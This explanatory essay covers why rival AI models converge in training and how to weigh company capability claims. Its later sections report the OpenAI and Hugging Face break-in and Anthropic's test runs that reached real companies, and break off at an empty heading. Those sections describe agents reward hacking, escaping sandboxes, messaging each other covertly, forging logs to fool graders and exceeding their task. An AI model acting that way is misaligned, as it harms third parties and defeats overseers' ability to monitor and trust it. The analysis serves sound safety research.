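# Why AI models from rival companies behave alike, and how to tell real capability from publicity

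## How models are trained, and how to weigh a company's claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. The best-known models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete for the same customers, train their models separately and keep most of the details secret. Yet the models behave alike. They cheat on tests in similar ways, flatter their users and often give the same answer to a question that has thousands of good ones. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during security tests. Convergence is the growth of such similarity between separately trained models.

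Most of what outsiders learn about a model comes first from the company that built it. Companies make capability claims, which are public statements about what a model can do, including statements that it is dangerous. Many of these appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. When a company reports striking behaviour, a reader has to work out what caused it and how far to believe the company's account. Finding the cause takes some knowledge of training, and judging the account takes a little probability.

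### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The big companies do not publish their recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained its models. The larger one has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and took about 56 days to train on 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 of those days. The main pretraining phase used 5.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

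A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and trivia about the 2009 calendar.

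Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. The model trains on example answers and learns to reply by imitating them. People wrote most of the examples in the early years, but other models now write most of them because, as Lambert reports, a strong model produces better answers at scale than most human writers can. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries things, a person or program gives the results a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for rewards that come from people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. Under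 the standard Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so they choose an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. It also picks up the raters' biases, and Lambert lists a liking for long answers and for agreement among those that pass into the finished model.

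The alternative is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. For maths, Ettinger and colleagues used software that compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, they ran test cases, and for instruction following, they wrote functions that check whether a response kept to the constraints in the prompt. Only general chat needed a judge, and for that they used another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

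Companies increasingly package such checks into training environments, each of which is a task together with its tools and scoring. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical environment as a software project with a known bug, the tools to edit and run it, and a grader that runs the tests. The grader covers only what its designers thought to check, so a model can get a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The interviewees gave the example of a model that fixes the bug by looking up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. They rated resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

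Reinforcement learning (RL) used to be a small part of training. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on RL and 2.8 million on pretraining the base model, a share Lambert puts at about 5%. The share has since been rising at the leading companies, which is one reason to look closely at what RL does to a model.

### What the reward does to a model

The standard objective has two parts, a reward to raise and a penalty for straying from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues write it in this form:

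maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. The symbol π stands for the model in training, π_ref for the model at the start of RL, and E for the average over the answers the model gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows large when the model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this change.

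This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* is one of many papers to derive it, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) needs only a few lines: require the probabilities to add up to 1, set the derivative for each answer to zero, and what remains is that the new log-probability of an answer equals the old one, plus r/β, plus a constant that is the same for all answers. Undoing the logarithm gives

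π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that depends only on the reward, and rescale so that the total is 1. Two companies that use the same reward and the same β apply the same factors. What they apply them to is their own.

Suppose two companies train models on a task with broken tests, so that an honest solution fails and only a shortcut earns a reward of 1. One model starts out taking the shortcut in 1% of attempts and the other in 4%. The factor exp(1/β) multiplies each model's odds of taking the shortcut, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't.

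| β | Odds multiplied by | Model that starts at 1% | Model that starts at 4% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before RL | 1 | 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 24% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 86% | 26 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 |

Moderate training widens the gap between the two models' rates of cheating, because the second model started with about four times the odds of cheating and keeps that ratio throughout. The gap closes only as both rates approach 100%. Two companies with the same faulty reward could therefore report quite different rates of cheating if one trained its model a little harder than the other.

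If a model starts with exactly zero probability of taking a shortcut, no reward can raise that probability. Much the same is true in practice, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A shared reward therefore can't by itself produce the same shortcut in different models. Pretraining or fine-tuning must first lead each model to take the shortcut at least occasionally.

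When many answers earn the same reward, however, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) has a toy example in which the starting model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong answers share the other half. Removing the wrong answers raises the correct ones to 20%, 44% and 36%. A rival model that began at 30%, 10% and 10% would end at 60%, 20% and 20%. Both models would then always answer correctly but still favour different answers. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) extends the result to rewards with several levels, where answers at the same level keep their starting proportions.

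Exact ties may be rarer than they look, though. If a reward model scores one style of answer 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring style by only 2.7 at β = 0.1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If the people who rate answers for several companies share a slight preference, training with a low enough β could turn it into a uniform habit in those companies' models.

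All of this describes the optimum, which real training follows only roughly. Many developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert says it is still usual in RL from human feedback, but Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3 and called that common practice. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, found successful recipes both with and without it. One team in the survey dropped the penalty because it kept the model so close to its starting point that scores on a maths competition stopped improving.

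Without the penalty, the objective no longer has a single best solution. As Dymetman points out, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that varies its correct answers, so the outcome depends on the path training takes, which usually leads to less variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity keeps falling when the penalty is absent, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the fall to maximising average reward itself. A weak penalty may not help much. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with little regularisation and equal rewards, even the optimum tends to concentrate on a single region of good answers. This is compatible with the arithmetic of ties, since a model that starts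 out heavily skewed towards some answers stays skewed towards them.

Convergence depends on whether different models narrow onto the same answers. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this by pretraining small models from scratch on maths solutions in recognisable formats, some written as code and some in prose. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Within one pass through the questions, a model would settle almost entirely on one format. A tenfold increase in β, the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, preserved some of the prose answers, with about the same accuracy.

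Models usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one code format in pretraining, the model settled on that format even though another had been more accurate at the start, and it scored worse overall. The optimum would have kept some correct answers in the other format, so the model narrowed more than the formula accounts for. Size also affected the result, with 150-million-parameter models settling on code and a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture settling on prose. These are tiny models doing school maths, so the findings may not carry over to frontier models. But they show that RL can make each model more uniform without making different models alike.

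### Rival explanations of similarity

Shared rewards explain convergence best where a reward singles out one behaviour that every model already shows occasionally. Elsewhere other causes may do as well or better. The main candidates are these:

- Companies reward the same results, such as passing tests and pleasing users, and RL pushes each model towards the same way of getting them.
- Companies pretrain on much the same text, so their models start with the same habits and the same likely answers.
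- Companies train on the outputs of each other's models, deliberately or because those outputs are all over the web, and this distillation carries habits across along with skills.
- Companies buy tasks and tests from the same suppliers, flaws included.
- The measurement is flawed, and a worn-out or badly built test makes different models look the same.

These channels can easily operate together, and Olmo 3 has at least three of them. Ettinger and colleagues drew on largely the same types of text as other open projects. They built their preference data by pairing answers from a large Qwen model with worse answers from a small one, took many of their RL problems from public collections, and had a Qwen model judge chat responses. If Olmo 3 and Qwen shared some mannerism, it would be hard to say which channel was responsible.

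Closed companies also have a financial reason to use the same training environments. Suppliers sell environments either to one customer or to several, and two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. The number of companies that choose the shared deals is not public.

Some of the tests used to compare models are flawed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how researchers test language models. One work it discusses examined 60 widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are so close that the test barely separates them. Another reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two models with nearly equal scores on a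 saturated test may have little else in common.

The explanations predict different things, so an investigator could in principle tell them apart. If shared text is responsible, the similarity should already be there after pretraining. If shared rewards are responsible, it should grow during RL and weaken when somebody changes the reward. Distillation should carry over oddities that no sensible grader would reward, and similarity caused by a faulty test should disappear when someone rebuilds the test. Outsiders can rewrite a test, but they can seldom get hold of a leading company's pretrained model or learn what the company rewarded.

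### How much an announcement should count

That leaves outsiders depending on the companies' word, and the arithmetic for weighing it is already on the table. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the optimum above is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof. The starting model corresponds to the belief before the evidence, and the factor exp(r/β) corresponds to the evidence. For a capability claim the same rule reads:

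odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim, however impressive it sounds.

Suppose a company announces that its new model can do something remarkable, and a well-informed reader would have given this a 30% chance beforehand. The company would announce it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true, and might still announce it with probability 0.6 if the claim is false or true only in some flattering sense. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 4.5:7. The announcement is therefore weak evidence, raising the probability from 30% to about 39%.

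Suppose an outside laboratory then tests the model in an independent evaluation, meaning one run or checked by people who do not work for the developer. A model with the ability passes with probability 0.9, and a model without it passes with probability 0.1. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that the claim is true from 39% to about 85%. A fail would lower it to about 7%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows such probabilities exactly, but small changes to them would not alter the ranking. The test is stronger evidence than the press release because a model without the ability would probably fail the test, while a false claim has a fair chance of appearing in a press release.

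Selective publication can weaken this evidence. If a company commissions five such tests and publishes only a pass, a model without the ability has a 41% chance of passing at least one (assuming that the tests err independently). The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to about 2.4, and the probability that the model has the ability is about 61% instead of 85%. It therefore matters who chose the test and whether the tester was free to publish a failure. Similar care applies to system cards, which Ulurmak and Kurban treat as authoritative on what procedure a company says it followed, but not as independent evidence of how safe its model is compared with others.

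The 0.6 in the example reflects a company's reasons to overstate. A dramatic result can raise money from investors and win customers. Even a warning of danger can help a company, since it implies that the company's model is powerful and may encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. A company may also understate a result to hide an advance from competitors, or because it worries that an admission of harm will turn up in a lawsuit. Claims that hurt the company making them tend to have a higher likelihood ratio, because few companies would invent them.

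A company's silence is also weaker evidence against an advance if the company tends to keep its advances secret. With the numbers above, the absence of an announcement would have lowered the 30% to about 10%, because the company would rarely have left a real advance unannounced. If it would have kept quiet about a real advance half the time, the probability would have fallen much less.

A reader can weigh a second company's announcement in the same way, starting from the 39% reached after the first. For example, both announcements might support a claim about the whole field, such as that the current generation of models can break into well-defended networks. If the second company reaches its verdict independently, and would announce with the same probabilities of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, its statement multiplies the odds by another 1.5 and raises the probability to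 about 49%. But the first announcement may put pressure on the second company to show that it has not fallen behind. If it would then say something similar with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, the ratio drops to 1.1 and the probability rises only to about 42%. The agreement between the companies would be much stronger evidence if the second had promised before the first announcement to publish its result either way, or if one outside laboratory had tested both models on tasks that neither company had seen.

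## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

The victim in the first case was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend. An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The company's staff had analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and informed law enforcement, but they did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

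OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's security staff to the company's own test runs, and they connected these to the attack the next day. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 in its post *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

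OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and entered outside systems to look for material that would help them pass. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and an unreleased research model.

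On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. The events in OpenAI's report begin in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal service, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

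The agents' traffic took the service down on July 4. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents had a new message board on July 8. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13.

The July 21 post credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate for the July 19 alert, but the post omits the earlier warnings from May and June.

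### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI's explanation begins with reinforcement learning. After the incident, its researchers reviewed old training records, using other models to read the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. In one training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating became more common as training continued. Agents searched for hidden files and scoring code and tested the limits of the machines they were working on.

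Some of this behaviour earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high reward. Another had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular timestamp. The interface offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI reports that rewards in cases like these reinforced the behaviour, and it thinks this may have contributed to what the research model did in July.

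The formula for reinforcement learning describes this process, in which rewards make a model do more often something it already does occasionally. If rewards cause cheating, it should increase during this stage of training, and OpenAI reports that it did. But a model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it can succeed at cheats that a weaker model would fail at. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with the faulty tasks repaired and see whether cheating still increased. Its August account describes no such experiment. It does describe new graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. If cheating falls once these are in use, that would be some evidence that the old rewards caused it.

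Some of OpenAI's training tasks were faulty. OpenAI reports that in early May one task referred to online files the agent could not open, and another depended on a missing protein data file. The second led to the first known post on the message board, in which an agent asked whether anyone had the file. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but says that at the scale of its training it is hard to be sure every problem can be solved as planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from before the August reports, had raised the concern that if training environments contain tasks a model can pass only by cheating, the model learns that honest work fails. Companies buy some of their environments from the same suppliers, so a flaw of this kind could reach several of them, though OpenAI has not said where its faulty tasks came from.

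ExploitGym had the same defect. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning it allowed them, and it had allowed some of them far more than its customers get. OpenAI wants its models to be persistent because long jobs need it. Here the agents rarely gave up, and they went further outside the rules the longer they worked on a hopeless task.

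The published paper on ExploitGym describes a grader that checks whether the model has the right secret string and whether it got the string through the intended weakness. Most of the agents involved already had the right string because they had worked out how the benchmark generates it. They had also read about the second check and wrote that it would catch them, so they spent days looking for a way past it. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the second check. The agents could have submitted the string they had, and nothing they did at Hugging Face could raise their scores. This looks like reward-seeking, a learned tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader will score highly, although distinguishing that from simple persistence requires controlled experiments.

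OpenAI traces the message board to another part of training, in which it teaches its models to divide work among several agents and gives them a tool for talking to each other. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to leave notes, which other agents found and answered. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run OpenAI examined, but the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from tasks where cooperation was allowed.

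The agents also took instructions from one another too readily. One paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission.

OpenAI adds that the test conditions made this worse. When its researchers later gave models the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The researchers presumably tested other models, since OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, and the monitors it had in July were not running on these tests.

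### What the outside investigators found

Two researchers from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

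The investigators count roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The split also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't show that Sol behaved better. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had a general method for producing the secret strings, and they then organised large projects to make the cheating look legitimate. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents picked at random had at some point taken on work that originated with it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the rest.

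Most of this agrees with OpenAI's account, including the impossible tasks and the misreading of the grader. The differences are worth examining because Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

In July OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and its technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so as to fool it. OpenAI's August summary also describes the agents' worries about the scorer, so by then the two accounts differed only in emphasis. The difference still matters for naming the behaviour, because the agents already had the answers and were trying to hide how they had got them, rather than stealing answers as a shortcut.

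There is a sharper disagreement about the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them, about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed how the agents set up the forgeries. The two statements are hard to reconcile as written, but OpenAI may mean that the forgeries misled nobody, or that its graders and monitors use a different record.

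The reports also leave different impressions of how many agents held back. OpenAI quotes several that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack accelerated and found that more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues also cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, well above OpenAI's 22%. OpenAI counted tasks for which no model had ever produced the right string, while the higher figure counts tasks that are impossible through the intended weakness, and an agent can sometimes get the string another way.

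The investigators acknowledged limits to their work. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the copy posted to the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry.

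The biggest gap in explaining why models behave this way is that the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. Astral Codex Ten reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suspected some of the models had never been trained in good behaviour. Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model was not one of the versions that companies deliberately train to refuse nothing, but OpenAI removed part of their account of the model's training. The claims about rising cheating, reinforcement and carry-over from teamwork therefore all rest on OpenAI's word. They are believable partly because they reflect badly on the company. An outsider could confirm them only with the kind of access METR has since asked for, which includes running the models involved and analysing their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*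 reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

### The charge of a publicity stunt

Some commenters on social media thought the whole incident was a sales pitch. The better critics accepted that the break-in happened but accused OpenAI of turning a security failure into a display of strength. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, remarked that if he had committed a computer felony, lawyers, not the marketing team, would have written his press release. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called OpenAI's post a PR announcement first and an apology second.

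Several passages in OpenAI's July 21 post support his argument. The post called the incident "unprecedented", spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and described the pre-release research model as "even more capable" than Sol, which sounds like advertising for the next product, though OpenAI said a week later that it had never meant to release that model. The post also includes a warm quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive and encourages security teams to apply for special access to OpenAI's models. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* quotes Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Gebru also objected to the word "partnership" for what had happened.

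OpenAI also had products and shares to sell. Scientific American noted that the breach came as OpenAI and other AI companies were pushing into cybersecurity, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its rival Anthropic had attracted a lot of attention for the hacking abilities of a model called Mythos. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up and had ignored many warnings that a breakaway hacking incident could follow. Its staff were reportedly unsurprised when one did. A separate Scientific American article, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes experts who thought the testing was badly contained.

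For the first weeks, OpenAI did not explain how its two models had worked together or which of its controls had failed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) lists some of those who complained, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and John Schulman, one of its founders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points he wanted clarified. He later became one of the three outside investigators.

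The most persuasive reply is that Hugging Face published five days before OpenAI and did not name it, as Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent*. Hugging Face also complained in its post that the commercial models it first tried had refused to help analyse the attack, so it used an open Chinese model instead. An advertisement for OpenAI would be unlikely to include that complaint. Hugging Face did have its own interests. Its business benefits when people trust open models, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. But those interests gave it no reason to help OpenAI stage a crime.

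The disclosure also exposed OpenAI to legal trouble. Forlini (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, but the law on agents is unclear. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), records an official investigation by Alabama. The legal risk may be a little smaller than this suggests, because Hutchins pointed out that the crime lies in hacking a website knowingly, which OpenAI could deny.

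OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. Astral Codex Ten took the pause as evidence against the theory that the incident was hype, but promised to admit it was wrong if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway. Only OpenAI can say whether it did. The investigation used 3 million chip-hours, which experts told Forlini were worth between $4 million and $15 million, though that may have come out of the existing research budget.

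Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the marketing theory ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He concedes that a company might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of extraordinary ability, but doubts that the gain outweighs the harm. That concession grants most of Hutchins's argument. The replies make it very unlikely that OpenAI staged the break-in, but they don't show that its account was candid.

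### Weighing three separate questions

Much of the disagreement arose because people were answering different questions. One was whether the break-in really happened and was unplanned. The tone of OpenAI's post is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a company with a good marketing team would put a flattering gloss on both a real accident and a staged one.

Hugging Face's report is strong evidence that the attack happened. Suppose a company that had suffered such an attack would have a 0.5 probability of publishing a report within days, without knowing the culprit. A hoax would require two companies to agree on a false report to law enforcement and their staff to keep quiet, so a probability of 0.01 for the same report without an attack seems generous. The report is then 50 times as likely if the attack was real. A reader who started at even odds would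 end up 98% confident that it was real, and a cynic who started at 10% would end up about 85% confident.

The outside investigation adds to this evidence, but less than it would have if OpenAI hadn't supplied the data. Hugging Face reported cutting the intruders off on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues saw in the transcripts that the agents lost access then. If this match and the 1,300 long, messy transcripts are five times as likely with a real break-in as with a fake one, the cynic's probability that the break-in happened rises to about 97%.

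Whether the break-in shows high capability depends on how the term is defined. Turning off the safeguards, which critics often mention, has little to do with ability, because safeguards restrict what a model will do without changing its underlying skills. Scientific American quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, as saying that testing without safeguards is "totally normal". At a minimum, the incident shows that a very large group of agents, with safeguards off and enormous budgets, can break into a real company's systems with nobody directing them.

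The break-in is much weaker evidence of what one agent can do reliably. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking in alone, the probability that at least one would succeed is 86%. If each had a one in 100 chance, success would be practically certain. A break-in is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the far more skilled agents. This calculation is crude because the real agents shared their discoveries, but that sharing makes it even harder to credit any one agent with the result. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

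Alderson says Hugging Face is harder to defend than most companies because outsiders' code and models can run in an enormous number of places on its systems. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agents had invented no wholly new method of hacking, but stood out for how they combined weaknesses and kept going. Both points are reasons to lower estimates of what the agents could do elsewhere. However, some of the weaknesses were previously unknown, and outside companies had to fix them.

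Controlled tests that count successes and failures would be far better evidence. In July, OpenAI cited such tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which showed models such as Sol getting better at long, multi-step attacks on practice networks. Outsiders cannot test the research model that carried out most of the July break-in, because OpenAI has deactivated it. Even the METR and Redwood team could not run it.

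A claim is also better evidence when it commits a company to act against its own interests. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" level for hacking ability, and Platformer notes that reaching it commits the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July OpenAI quickly called the incident unprecedented but left the question of the formal level for a later review. A "critical" rating would have suited a company that simply wanted to look dangerous, but not one that wanted to keep working. A prompt "critical" rating would therefore have been stronger evidence of capability than the post's description of the incident.

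Commentators disagreed about whether the model "went rogue". The phrase came mostly from headlines and commentators, and OpenAI's post of July 21 never uses it. Woodward rejected it because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Newport agreed, arguing that such systems are meant to get round restrictions and break into servers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended.

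The transcripts support Hobbhahn's view. The agents had instructions to use one particular weakness in one particular target, and many wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, then joined in anyway. If an agent that knowingly exceeds its task would write this half the time, and an agent that thinks the attack is part of its task would write it one time in twenty, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the first explanation.

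The evidence is against anything more sinister. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to tamper with their records always wrote about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. An agent with hostile aims of its own would have had more reason to worry about people. But the model that sorted through the transcripts tended to adopt the agents' point of view, which weakens this evidence. According to Platformer, three people also told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

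Calling the models "rogue" also shifts the blame onto them. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the story had become one about a misbehaving model when it could have been about a botched experiment. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, suspects the wording is less calculated. He thinks many people at these companies have expected AI to go rogue for years, and so they read events that way. If he is right, they would have used much the same words whatever the models had done, so their wording is weak evidence of what happened.

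What people at OpenAI did is more informative. They gave agents impossible tasks and huge budgets, ran them without the monitors they used elsewhere, and let a run continue on June 27 after tracing an alarm to it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Combs, compared the announcement to a chemical company reporting that an especially potent product had eaten through its container. He said people would ask about the container rather than admire the chemical.

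## Anthropic's models break into real companies during tests

OpenAI's admission of July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases of a model breaking into a real organisation. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

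The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. They ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other, and Claude could reach the internet.

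Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's break-in the most damaging. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into the systems of a company unrelated to its exercise, then identified the company as real and stopped.

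Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. The rate is probably this low because a model rarely had both an open connection and a reason to use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access that same month, the model overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

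### How Anthropic's account changed

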